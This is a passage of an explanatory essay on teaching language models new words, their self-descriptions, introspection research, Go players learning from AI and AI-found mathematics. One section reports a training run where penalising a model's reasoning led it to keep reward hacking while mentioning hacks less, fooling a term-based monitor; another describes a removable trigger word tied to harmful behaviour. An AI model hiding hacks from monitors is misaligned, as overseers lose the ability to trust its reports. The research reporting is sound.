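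Longer answers were not always better ones. When asked for a tiramisu recipe of 600 to 1,000 words, plain Gemma wrote 344. With the new word its recipe was long enough, but it listed ladyfingers among the ingredients and never used them. It also warned against using too little powdered sugar, which wasn't on the list. (Gemma's shorter recipe had faults too, such as "espresso-soaked" ladyfingers soaked in milk.)

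The second word was meant to produce varied responses. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote up to five different responses to the same request. For a prompt requesting the third response, for example, the training data marked Gemini's third response as preferable to its second. The researchers then tested the word on a task quite unlike the training data, in which Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9.

If Gemma guesses number i with probability pᵢ, and each number is equally likely to be correct, the chance of finding the correct one within n guesses is

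P(n) = (1/9) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

A model that guesses uniformly has pᵢ = 1/9 for every number, so its chance of guessing the right one within n guesses is 1 − (8/9)ⁿ. That is 69% after 10 guesses and over 99% after 40. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7. A model that guessed only those two would have at most a 2/9 (22%) chance, and Gemma's was about 20% after 100 guesses. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied, so it needed far fewer.

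Gemma learned the word from ordinary requests and then applied it to numbers, which is good evidence that the word carried a general concept. It is weaker evidence that Gemma needed a word, because the experiment didn't compare using the word with raising the model's temperature. A higher temperature makes a model choose less probable tokens more often, which can also make its answers more varied.

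The third word stood for Gemma's own idea of a good answer. Gemma wrote seven answers to each question and rated them from 1 to 5. The highest-rated became the chosen answer and the lowest-rated the rejected one. Afterwards, the researchers asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, or "extremely not" good, and had Gemma rate 50 of each. The "extremely" good answers averaged 3.8 and the "extremely not" good ones averaged 3.2.

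The training prompts hadn't included "not", so Gemma must have combined the new word with an old one. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, it refused, claiming it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. This fits its ratings, which were low for refusals and for answers that disputed a question's premise, even when the refusal or dispute was justified. But the difference of 0.6 is small, and there is no score for Gemma's ordinary answers. Gemma gives most answers a 4, so the new word may have done little to improve them, and "not" may account for most of the difference.

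### Seven familiar concepts

The October study used a newer model, Gemma-3-4B. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for each of seven concepts, using 700 questions with three pairs of answers each, and tested it on 100 other questions. They measured success by how much of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the chosen training answers the word closed:

gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (training score − usual score)

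| Concept | Usual answers | Training answers | With the new word | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text (words) | 778 | 1,512 | 1,046 | 36% |
| Short text (words) | 787 | 90 | 54 | 105% |
| Single sentence (sentences) | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 98% |
| Frequent use of "like" (% of words) | 0.3 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 103% |
| Flattery (1–10) | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 103% |
| Refusal (1–10) | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 95% |
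| Wrong answer (1–10) | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 103% |

The average is 92%. It would be 101% without long text, where the new word made the model's answers only about 270 words longer, compared with 734 for the training answers. A figure above 100% means that the model's answers showed more of the concept than the training answers did, which isn't necessarily an improvement.

With a simpler loss that only raised the probability of the chosen answers, the average fell to 70%, but the effect varied by concept. The word for "like" closed only 30% of its gap and the word for long text only 4%, while the words for short text, single sentences and wrong answers did about as well as before or slightly better.

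The researchers also tried to teach Gemma five of the concepts by putting ten examples in the prompt, without any training. This closed 46% of the gap on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model, closed 96% with the same kind of prompt. Stronger models may therefore often be able to learn a new word from examples, as people do, although someone would have to supply the examples again in each new conversation.

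Harder tests came from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. The model had to work concepts such as "references to islands and geographical locations" into answers on other subjects. An answer about getting a promotion might describe having "no way to get to the promotion mainland". An AI judge gave each answer 0 to 2 points each for expressing the concept, fluency and following the instruction. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made it zero.

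On four of the five concepts, the new word did about as well as a full English description. On the fifth, references to payments and salaries, the word scored 1.54 and the description scored 1.72. The word got full marks for mentioning payments but only 1.56 for following the instruction, because Gemma sometimes talked about money instead of answering the question.

The AxBench comparison matters because it includes the obvious alternative of telling the model in English what is wanted. The October study reports no such comparison for the seven simpler concepts with Gemma, but *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* includes one for two concepts on Mistral 7B. For answers under 50 words, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and an English instruction closed 94.8%. For answers that a schoolchild could follow, the word closed 69.2% and the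 instruction closed 85.7%.

Fine-tuning did worse than the new word on both concepts. For short answers it scored −16.5%, because the fine-tuned model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Measured by the median answer, it closed 86.9% of the gap. The researchers used the same settings for both methods and didn't look for the best ones for fine-tuning, so this doesn't show that new words are generally better.

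### Using several new words together

In the Mistral experiment, a prompt that contained both new words still closed 84.5% of the gap for short answers but only 23.4% for child-friendly ones. If new words usually interfere with each other like this, people can't build many sentences out of them. The position paper claims that being able to combine words into sentences is one of their main advantages over lists of features.

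How well words combine depends partly on how researchers train them. In the October study, Hewitt and colleagues first trained new words for Gemma using only the sentence "Give me a ~concept answer". The words worked almost perfectly in that sentence, but the average fell to 75% across several wordings and to 52% in prompts with two new words. Training the words again for about ten times as long, with ten different wordings and six negated ones, raised these averages to 96% and 76%. A further change, which discouraged unusually large embeddings, raised the first average to 105% but lowered the second to 54%.

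In a separate experiment, the researchers trained three new words together. "Short" meant an answer with fewer characters than a reference answer, "numerical" meant one with more digits, and "likely" meant one to which Gemini gave a higher average probability. These goals conflict, since a shorter answer usually has room for fewer numbers. For comparison, the researchers put five training examples into the prompt instead of using the new words.

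For a combination, the score is the harmonic mean of the success rates. When the prompt asked for "numerical" and "likely" together, for example, the new words made 76.7% of answers numerical and 24.4% likely, which gives

2 × 0.767 × 0.244 / (0.767 + 0.244) = 0.37

| Request | Five examples | New words |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Numerical | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Likely | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Short and numerical | 0.57 | 0.55 |
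| Short and likely | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Numerical and likely | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| All three | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Examples worked better than the new words for "short", which is easy to see in a few answers. The new words had a clear advantage only for "likely" and some of its combinations. Five answers aren't enough for a person to tell what "likely" means, and apparently they weren't enough for Gemma either.

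The new word for "likely" seems to mean something more than "short". Adding it to a prompt that asked for "numerical" answers raised the share of likely answers from 10% to 24% without making more answers short. This is better evidence than Hewitt and colleagues' argument that only 4% of answers were short when the prompt asked for both. Much of the word's success may still have come from shortness, since 63% of the answers it produced on its own were short, and only 24% were likely when it was combined with "numerical" and few were short.

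Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained a new word for "and" in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*. They first made a token for each of 15 requirements, such as answering in Spanish or using 10 to 50 words. They ran the same frozen model twice, once with an English instruction and once with the token in its place, and trained the token until the model gave nearly the same probabilities in both cases. Then they froze these tokens and trained the "and" token on prompts that joined two of them. They kept it distinct from the others by penalising any overlap between its direction and theirs.

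The second stage left out four requirements, including answering in German. The "and" token still worked with these, and it could join three requirements although it had only joined two before. When requirements were combined, the tokens did better than English instructions, steering vectors or merged fine-tuned models, and using tokens and instructions together did better still. The models had up to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones combined the tokens more accurately.

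This is the best evidence so far that people can build new requests out of new words. But Radevski and colleagues found that the trained "and" was essential for new combinations, so such words may not simply join an existing language. The requirements were ones a computer can check automatically, like language, length and capital letters, and subtler ideas may be harder to combine. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) has the more ambitious goal of training words for separate skills that a model can combine without practising them together.

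### Recognising what a word names

A chess player who knows the word "fork" can carry one out when told to, but can also spot one in somebody else's game and tell it apart from a pin. In both studies by Hewitt and colleagues, the new words could appear only in the input, because the researchers blocked the models from writing them. In the position paper, they left teaching models when to use the new words to later research.

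Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, did teach models to write new words. A model chooses its next token using a second table, which has a row for each token it can write, so they trained a row there as well. They also trained the model on several kinds of question. In some, it saw an answer and had to name the distinctive behaviour or say whether the behaviour was present. In others, it had to say which of two answers contained more of the behaviour, or what change would remove it.

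In a pilot study on Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, they tested whether a model could use its new word to recognise the concept in unfamiliar answers. To pass, the model had to rate an answer with the concept above one without it at least 80% of the time and, when comparing two answers, pick the same one regardless of their order in at least 60% of pairs. Words trained on the varied questions passed for every model and concept, apart from one repeat run that narrowly missed. Words trained only on requests like "Give me a ~concept answer", as in the October study, failed in 11 of 12 combinations of model, concept and loss.

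The pilot suggests that the original training may produce a word that changes what a model writes without enabling the model to recognise the same thing elsewhere. However, the pilot didn't test how well the failed words controlled the models' answers, and it used different models from the October study. The problem seems fairly simple to fix, since the same examples were enough once the questions were more varied.

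Africa and Holmes then trained new words for larger models, with 27 to 32 billion parameters, to isolate bad behaviour rather than to build a shared vocabulary. They put a new word in front of harmful training examples, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, so that the model would connect the bad behaviour with the word. Then they deleted the word so that no user could type it. When they put it back, the behaviour returned, which shows that new words can have strong effects in larger models too. But on one coding task, four words trained in the same way let through between 4% and 14% of the unwanted behaviour, and the researchers found no reliable way to tell in advance which would work best.

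### Concepts the models already had

Almost all of these experiments used human concepts that already have names. Gemma could flatter people, refuse requests and write short answers before anyone gave it new words for these behaviours. The experiments therefore mostly relabelled concepts in the overlap, M∩H, in Kim's diagram. This is a sensible way to test a method because people can easily see whether it worked.

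The method may be less useful for H−M, the concepts that only people have. Since the rest of the network stays frozen, a new embedding can only draw on what the network can already do. No new embedding would teach *jeong* to a network trained only to sort animal photographs. A large language model has far more abilities to draw on, and a new word could pick out a combination of them that no existing word does, much as a dictionary defines new words with old ones. But if the model lacks an ability the concept requires, someone will have to change its weights.

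When an English description was available, new words did about as well as the description and sometimes worse. In AxBench and the Mistral experiment they had no clear advantage, and Radevski and colleagues found that single tokens were about as effective as instructions. These results fit the view that existing language is enough. New words did better when Gemma, a small model, failed to follow an instruction about length, and when a prompt combined several requirements. Those are useful gains in control, but English can already express a length of 600 words, so Gemma presumably missed it because it couldn't or didn't comply.

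Only two of the words came from anything like a machine's own concept. One stood for answers that Gemma rates as good. It had a modest effect, and people could have learned from Gemma's ratings that it scores refusals low. The other, "likely", is more interesting because people can define it but can't tell by reading which answers it applies to. But it carried information about Gemini's probabilities into Gemma, and people who used it learned nothing about which answers Gemini gives high probability.

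The chess experiments suggest a harder test. Researchers would start with pairs of answers that a model reliably distinguishes but that people can't tell apart or describe. They would train a word on those pairs and check that the model could follow it and recognise new examples. Then they would test whether people who studied the word in use could learn to sort the answers as the model does.

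## Whether a model can say truthfully what a new word means

People can also ask a model directly what a new word means. Hewitt and colleagues call the model's answer a self-verbalization. It may be a list of synonyms or a longer description, but it is always in ordinary language. The training examples contain answers of a certain kind but no description of them, so to give a correct self-verbalization, the model has to describe a meaning it has learned only from examples.

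A model asked what a new word means will usually give a definition, whether or not it can give an accurate one. Hewitt and colleagues therefore check the definition with a test they call plug-in evaluation. They replace the new word in the prompt with the model's definition, then measure whether the definition changes the model's answers in the same way the word did.

### Asking for a "lack answer"

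The idea came from an informal experiment in which Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word on one-sentence answers and asked Gemma-3-4B for ten synonyms. The response described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its list included "no", "lack", "absence" and "void". They had hoped for synonyms like "short" or "concise", and Hewitt recalls in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that they took the list for a negative result.

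Gemma was then asked for "a lack answer", and its replies shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so the request moved the average 65% of the way to the training length. Gemma's "lack" recipe for tiramisu ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that works as a synonym in models although people see no connection. Hewitt thinks "lack" describes the new word better than "single-sentence" does. Asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the clipped tone that both "lack" and the new word do.

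The oddness of the word may explain some of the shortening, but it can't explain all of it, because in a later test a "record answer" was as long as usual, at 42.8 sentences. A "text answer" had only 17.7, though, so "lack" is less special than it first seems. Some people might also guess that a "lack answer" leaves things out. Google made both models, so the result on Gemini doesn't show that other companies' models would treat the word the same way.

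### Synonyms and longer descriptions

Hewitt and colleagues then tested self-verbalizations of the words for their seven simple concepts. The table shows how much of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers each one closed. The first synonym is the one Gemma gave most often, and the researchers found the best synonym by trying them all.

| Concept | First synonym | Best synonym | Long description | New word |
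|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | −1% | 24% | 39% | 36% |
| Short text | 36% | 58% | 110% | 105% |
| Single sentence | 86% | 86% | 98% | 98% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 2% | 5% | 32% | 103% |
| Flattery | 17% | 33% | 100% | 103% |
| Refusal | 23% | 44% | 76% | 95% |
| Wrong answer | 13% | 24% | 127% | 103% |
| Average | 25% | 39% | 83% | 92% |

Long descriptions did nearly as well as the new words, and synonyms did much worse. One success, "statement" for single sentences, raises the synonyms' averages considerably. Without that concept, the first synonym closed 15% of the gap on average and the best synonym closed 31%.

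How sensible a synonym sounds does not reliably predict how well it works. For long text, Gemma suggested "detailed" and "lengthy", which most people would accept, but "detailed" made its answers slightly shorter and "lengthy" closed only 13% of the gap. "Unrivaled" is a less obvious synonym for flattery, yet asking for an "unrivaled" answer closed 25% of the gap.

Some of the long descriptions overshot their new words and others fell short, so the averages make the match look closer than it is. The average difference between a description and its own word is 18 percentage points, twice the difference between the descriptions' average and the words' average.

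The description for wrong answers overshot the most. It was an instruction for Gemma to reply often with a random word or string of characters. The training answers, however, came from a request for answers that were factually wrong, fatally flawed or otherwise incorrect. Gibberish is incorrect, so a judge who rates only how wrong an answer is can give it a high score, but the description would still mislead a reader about the training data.

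### Traces of the starting word

Some of Gemma's synonyms seem to describe the word that training started from, which was "accurate" for the three concepts about length and "single" for the other four.

Gemma's synonyms for the short-text word were "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" and "corresponding". For the word that made it say "like" all the time, it gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". In one reply about the single-sentence word, Gemma offered an example of an "accurate" answer, as if the user had asked for one.

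This is not too surprising, since training only has to change the model's answers, not erase the old meaning. It helps explain some machine-only synonyms. "Unrivaled" may have come from "single", by way of "unique", and happen to encourage compliments. But "lengthy" has little to do with "accurate", and "nonfunctional", one of the synonyms for refusals, has little to do with "single", so Gemma had also learned something about those concepts. Researchers could separate the two influences by training each word several times from different starting words and keeping only the synonyms that recur.

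### Who wrote the long descriptions

Hewitt and colleagues got the long descriptions in the table by giving Gemma a questionnaire with four requests, each worded three ways, for twelve questions in total. They asked for five synonyms, a description of what such responses are like, the sentiment Gemma would respond with, and an "honest and introspective" instruction that would cause the behaviour. They also wrote the opening words of each reply, such as "responses are characterized by", so that Gemma would address the question.

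They also asked Gemma the same questions without the new word. Then they gave both sets of replies to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, which condensed them into a single instruction.

Every question about a new word also ended with a request for an answer of the kind the word named, so Gemma often showed the behaviour while describing it. The clearest case is the new word for using "like" often. Gemma described its responses as focusing on "individual elements" and avoiding complex sentences. It never mentioned "like", but its replies were full of it ("it's, like, really, really clear"). Gemini's instruction was to use fillers such as "like" and "you know?" frequently. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini noticed the habit in Gemma's replies.

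Something similar may have happened with flattery. When asked what such responses were like, Gemma once called them "almost robotic" and twice called them clever and playful, while congratulating the user on an insightful question. Its description was more accurate when it was asked about its tone, and said it would acknowledge the user's "exceptional intellect". Gemini's instruction to open with a warm compliment on the user's intelligence or curiosity closed the whole gap. Gemini could have based that instruction on Gemma's remarks about tone or on the compliments themselves.

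Gemma's own description accounts for more of the success with the single-sentence word. It wrote that such responses were "complete, self-contained sentences expressed in exactly one sentence", which is clumsy but correct. For the wrong-answer word, Gemma's replies contradicted each other, so Gemini had to choose which to rely on. One reply described "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", another was a promise to be friendly and helpful, and a third was a proposed instruction to play a philosophical chatbot called Zenith.

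The 83% therefore measures what Gemma and Gemini could do together. To find out what Gemma's self-descriptions contributed, researchers could instead give Gemini ordinary answers that Gemma wrote with the new word, without asking Gemma what the word means. If Gemini's instructions then worked just as well, the self-descriptions would have added nothing.

### Whether the descriptions make the new words unnecessary

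If a paragraph of English controls a model almost as well as a new word does, the result also supports the view that existing language is enough. This complicates the argument of Hewitt and colleagues, who want self-verbalization to show how useful new words can be.

However, the experiment could hardly have shown that English is inadequate for describing these concepts. Hewitt and colleagues made the training answers by adding an English instruction to each question, such as "Be as concise as possible" or "Flatter the user in your answer as much as possible." Each concept therefore had an adequate English description before it had a new word, and that description was shorter than the one Gemini wrote.

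New words may still be useful for finding descriptions. Someone with a thousand texts that share a quality nobody can name could train a new word on them, ask the model what the word means and test the answer. If that worked, English would be enough to describe the quality, but the new word would have helped to find the description. Hewitt and colleagues have yet to try this on a concept they couldn't already describe. Hewitt says that nobody knows when models can describe what they have learned, and wonders whether it is harder when the concept is less tied to particular words. In this study, though, Gemma had the most trouble with the concept most tied to a particular word, the frequent use of "like".

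Machine-only synonyms are a problem for the view that existing language is enough. A translation into English helps people only if the English words mean the same to them as to the model. Someone told that a new word means "lack" would not expect a short recipe. Denamganaï proved that a translator could swap "rabbit" and "mouse" without reducing reconstruction accuracy. The "lack" case is a small example of a similar mismatch in practice.

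This evidence comes from one unusual phrase, so it doesn't show that Gemma misunderstands "lack" in general. Gemma may understand "a lack of rain" well. But a description could pass plug-in evaluation because of such phrases and still mislead human readers. A stricter test would also ask people to write answers that fit the description. If their answers resembled the model's, the description would probably mean much the same to both.

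### Descriptions that work and descriptions that are true

Plug-in evaluation tests whether a description causes the right behaviour. A description can pass this test and still be wrong about how the new word has its effect.

An instruction can work without describing anything. The prompt Hewitt and colleagues used to collect the single-sentence training answers offered a $5,000 tip. It worked very well, but that doesn't show that the new word means "worth $5,000" or that the model associates the word with money. Gemma's account of "lack" has the same fault, because "lack" shortens answers but the new word isn't Ancient Greek.

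A true description can also fail plug-in evaluation. In the earlier experiments on length, a smaller Gemma model never wrote 600 words when a prompt in plain English required it, so the description "at least 600 words" would have failed even though it was true of the training answers.

To test a claim about the mechanism, researchers would have to look inside the model. They could run it once with the new word and once with the description, then copy activations from one run into the other, as reverse engineers do to test their explanations. If the word and the description work through the same internal state, the swap should change the model's answers very little. If the answers do change, the description probably produces a similar result through a different mechanism.

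### Reports on trained habits

Other experiments give some reason to think that models can report on themselves. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models on examples of a behaviour, such as a risky betting strategy, without describing it. The models then became more likely to produce words that describe the behaviour, such as "risky". Hewitt and colleagues point out that most of these descriptions had a fixed format or came from measuring the probability of a word chosen in advance. Gemma had to write its descriptions in its own words. Betley and colleagues also changed their models by fine-tuning them, whereas Gemma stayed the same apart from one new embedding.

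A model might describe its habits correctly by noticing what it tends to write, as an outside observer could. To test whether models can do better than an observer, *Looking Inward* (2024) trained them to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and compared them with other models trained on the same data. The models predicted their own behaviour better than the others did, and adjusted their predictions when their behaviour was changed. This suggests that they had some information about themselves that the others couldn't get from the data. Self-verbalization needs the same comparison. If Gemma could describe its new words better than another model that had read all of Gemma's answers, self-verbalization would be more than a convenient way to summarise a model's behaviour.

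### Reports on inserted concepts

Even a correct prediction of behaviour doesn't show that a model can report what is going on inside it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests this ability by adding the vector for a known concept to a model's activations and examining how this affects what the model reports about its own state. Conversation alone can't distinguish real introspection from plausible invention, but here Lindsey could compare the model's report with the concept he had added.

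Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the inserted concept and named it correctly in about 20% of trials, according to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, and less advanced models did much worse. Lindsey told Transformer that the ability had emerged without training. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, trace it largely to post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so Lindsey presumably meant that nobody had trained the models for this specific task.

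Macar and colleagues also found that the models often missed an inserted concept but never reported one when there was none. The models may be able to detect more than they normally report, because removing the internal directions associated with refusing requests improved detection by about 50%.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's detection experiment on large open models. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify the inserted concept. In those cases, they tended to name a common, concrete concept unrelated to it.

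The embedding of a new word is also an unusual vector, although it enters with the prompt rather than in the middle of the network. A model might likewise detect that the word is strange and then make up a meaning. Gemma's Ancient Greek looks like such an invention. Gemma is far smaller than the Claude models that succeeded in a fifth of trials, so larger models may describe new words more reliably.

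### What happens when training rewards the explanation

Training can also make a model's account of itself less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

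Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run with a penalty on the model's reasoning. The run was not part of any released model. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

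Fewer hacks went from open to hidden than the 61% implies. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, 11 silent and 89 open. If hacks increased by 26%, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 silent and 80 open. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, but open ones would have fallen by only about a tenth. So most of the 61% must come from the model using fewer of the terms when it did mention a hack. A monitor that searched for those terms would have reported a large drop in hacking even though hacking increased.

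Nobody trained Gemma to describe its new words well, which is one reason to take its descriptions seriously even when they are odd. If developers rewarded self-verbalizations for sounding right to people, they would encourage plausible inventions. Rewarding high scores in plug-in evaluation would instead favour any text that changes the model's answers, including machine-only synonyms such as "lack". As with tools that turn activations into text, it would be safer to reward descriptions for helping people predict the model's behaviour, in this case its responses to new prompts containing the word.

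## Whether people can keep learning from machines

People can learn from a machine by watching what it does or studying what it has produced, even if it never describes its concepts. Conversation could add a lot to both, but there is much less evidence about its effect.

### What Go players learned by watching

After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, other superhuman Go programs became public and professionals began to train with them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, measured how their play changed. They collected more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. KataGo, a superhuman program, then chose its own move in each position. Their Decision Quality Index (DQI) compares the two moves:

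DQI = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo estimates a 52% chance of winning after its own move and 49% after the player's, the player's move scores 97.

Average quality changed little for 66 years, then rose quickly after 2016. Players also departed from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. For each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move at which the sequence differed from every earlier game in their database, and subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game that becomes new at move 10 scores 50. This score tends to fall over the years as more sequences enter the database, but it rose sharply after 2016.

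The table uses their estimates to compare these novel moves with all the others, adjusting for differences between players and stages of the game. Zero is the quality of the other moves before superhuman AI.

| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Novel moves improved by about 1.1 points and the others by 0.6. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI improved human play partly by encouraging players to try new moves. But novel moves were still slightly worse than the rest, so perhaps AI mainly reduced the disadvantage of trying something new.

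Players might also have memorised the programs' moves without understanding them. Shin and colleagues tested this and found that quality rose even among moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also rose for moves 21 to 50, although by move 21, 99% of games already differ from every earlier game. Finally, it rose for replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations, when a memorised sequence would no longer apply.

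These tests are better at ruling out memorisation of whole openings than of shorter sequences within them. A player can memorise a sequence for one corner and use it in a game that is new everywhere else. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *The dual edges of AI* that professionals adopted such sequences after the first public release of a superhuman program in 2017. They studied the first eight moves of standard corner patterns. The most popular pattern of the AI era had almost never appeared before, but it soon made up 18.7% of all patterns played.

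Players also converged on fewer patterns. The four most common had made up 8 to 13% of the total, and this rose to as much as 37%. Choi and colleagues also used a measure of concentration that adds up the squares of the patterns' shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

It rose from about 0.005, the value for two hundred equally common patterns, to about 0.05, the value for twenty. The effective number of patterns therefore fell to about a tenth of what it had been.

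The strongest players changed the most. The ten leading patterns of 2021 accounted for 67% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 53% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that AI doesn't explain its moves, so only a very good player can work out why they are good. That is plausible, but their figures measure only how widely players adopted the patterns, which doesn't show that they understood them. According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, professionals now train by reproducing AI's moves instead of developing their own style.

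Some of the change in Go began before AlphaGo. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the fights on a board depend on each other. It treats each group of stones and each disputed area as a point in a network, and uses KataGo to estimate the strength of the links. Its measure, "strategic tension", is the network's leading eigenvalue, which grows when many points have strong links to each other. Two points joined by a link of strength 1 have a tension of 1, and three points all joined to each other by such links have a tension of 2.

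Tension in professional Go games has risen since 1980, bringing them closer to the games of neural-network programs. It peaked between 2016 and 2019, but the rise started around 2008. Cerioli and colleagues link the start to early programs such as Crazy Stone. But those programs were much weaker than AlphaGo, so players had less reason to copy them, and part of the change may have had other causes. General improvement among players is an unlikely one, because tension falls as players go from beginner to expert.

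Go players needed no new words to learn from AlphaGo's move 37, because they could already describe it as a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line. "Move 37" has since become a name, but players didn't need to learn it to play on the fifth line themselves. *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026) recounts that professionals were trying early fifth-line moves within months, and that commentators now recognise such moves as references to AlphaGo's game.

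But without names or descriptions, it is hard to tell what the players learned. Bau Lab's *Week 10* course notes point out that Shin and colleagues' results can't show which concepts people picked up, whereas the chess experiment with grandmasters started from particular concept vectors. Strategic tension may be part of what the players learned, but Cerioli and colleagues defined it long after the players' habits had changed.

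### Making sense of machine-made mathematics

Unlike a Go program's moves, a mathematical proof has to include reasons. In 2026 AI systems settled many well-known mathematical problems, and mathematicians then had to make sense of the results. The systems wrote in the existing language of mathematics, so their results are a good test of how far that language is enough for people to understand them.

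One of the shortest results is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. It held that if different inputs always give different outputs close to any given point, then they do so however far apart the inputs are. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* reports that in July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample he had found with the company's model Fable 5.

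The counterexample turns three numbers into three others. The shortest of its formulas is

2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all produce the same output. For example, this formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 for (1, −3/2, 13/2), and it also gives 0 for (0, 0, −1/4). *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the whole example with a proof checker on the day of the announcement.

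Checking the formulas doesn't explain why they work. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote about this a day later in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. He wrote that the example looks at first sight like "a massive miracle", because about 1,300 coefficients have to cancel out, while a typical polynomial of this size has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

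Mathematicians had already found a geometric explanation, which Tao rewrote with less specialised tools. It begins with the multiplication of polynomials:

1. Multiply a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. Three different pairs produce (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), because any of its factors could be the linear polynomial. Different inputs can therefore give the same output.
2. Require the linear and quadratic polynomials to have no root in common. If the linear one is x − 1 and both polynomials change slightly, the root near 1 must still belong to the linear one. The product therefore tells nearby pairs apart. (Doubling one polynomial and halving the other would leave the product unchanged, so an equation fixes their scale too.)
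3. The two polynomials have five coefficients between them. The equation from step 2 and another that fixes one coefficient of the cubic leave a three-dimensional set of pairs. With the right choice of coefficient, three ordinary numbers can label every pair in this set. Writing the multiplication in terms of those numbers gives Fable's formulas, apart from trivial changes.

Tao verified the last step by calculation, but had no completely satisfying geometric reason for it. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen used simple properties to explain which combinations of powers appear in the formulas, but they couldn't explain the coefficients that way.

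All of this can be explained in existing terms. Roots and factors are school mathematics, and Tao's equation for keeping the roots apart uses a standard quantity called the resultant. Mathematicians had to work out which familiar ideas the formulas combined, much as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's moves.

The Unique Games Conjecture was harder to understand. It concerns large systems of equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3, in arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The conjecture is that even when some assignment of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, which means roughly that no fast method is likely to exist. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof by one of its models, along with a version for the proof checker Lean.

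Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. It used earlier work without explaining how it avoided known impossibility results, and its citations were often irrelevant. Its central invention was a new code, which in this field means a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a few spot checks can expose errors. Moshkovitz could tell that the code was neither of two well-known ones, and called it "alien craziness".

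Over the next few weeks Moshkovitz studied the proof with other specialists, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture, and with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. By the end of October she was describing the new code as "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is a classic, and noise tests are also familiar in the field. Roughly, a noise test checks whether small random changes alter an answer. The phrase combines old words into a new name, as "houseboat" does. She also picked out smaller ideas that might be useful elsewhere, such as a quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one.

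Mathematicians therefore did want a name for the new code, but first they had to find the claims on which the proof depended, see how it avoided old obstacles and separate the new parts from the routine ones. The Lean version established that the proof was correct but did none of this. Here understanding came largely before the name, which is closer to Ayonrinde's order of teaching than to Hewitt and colleagues'.

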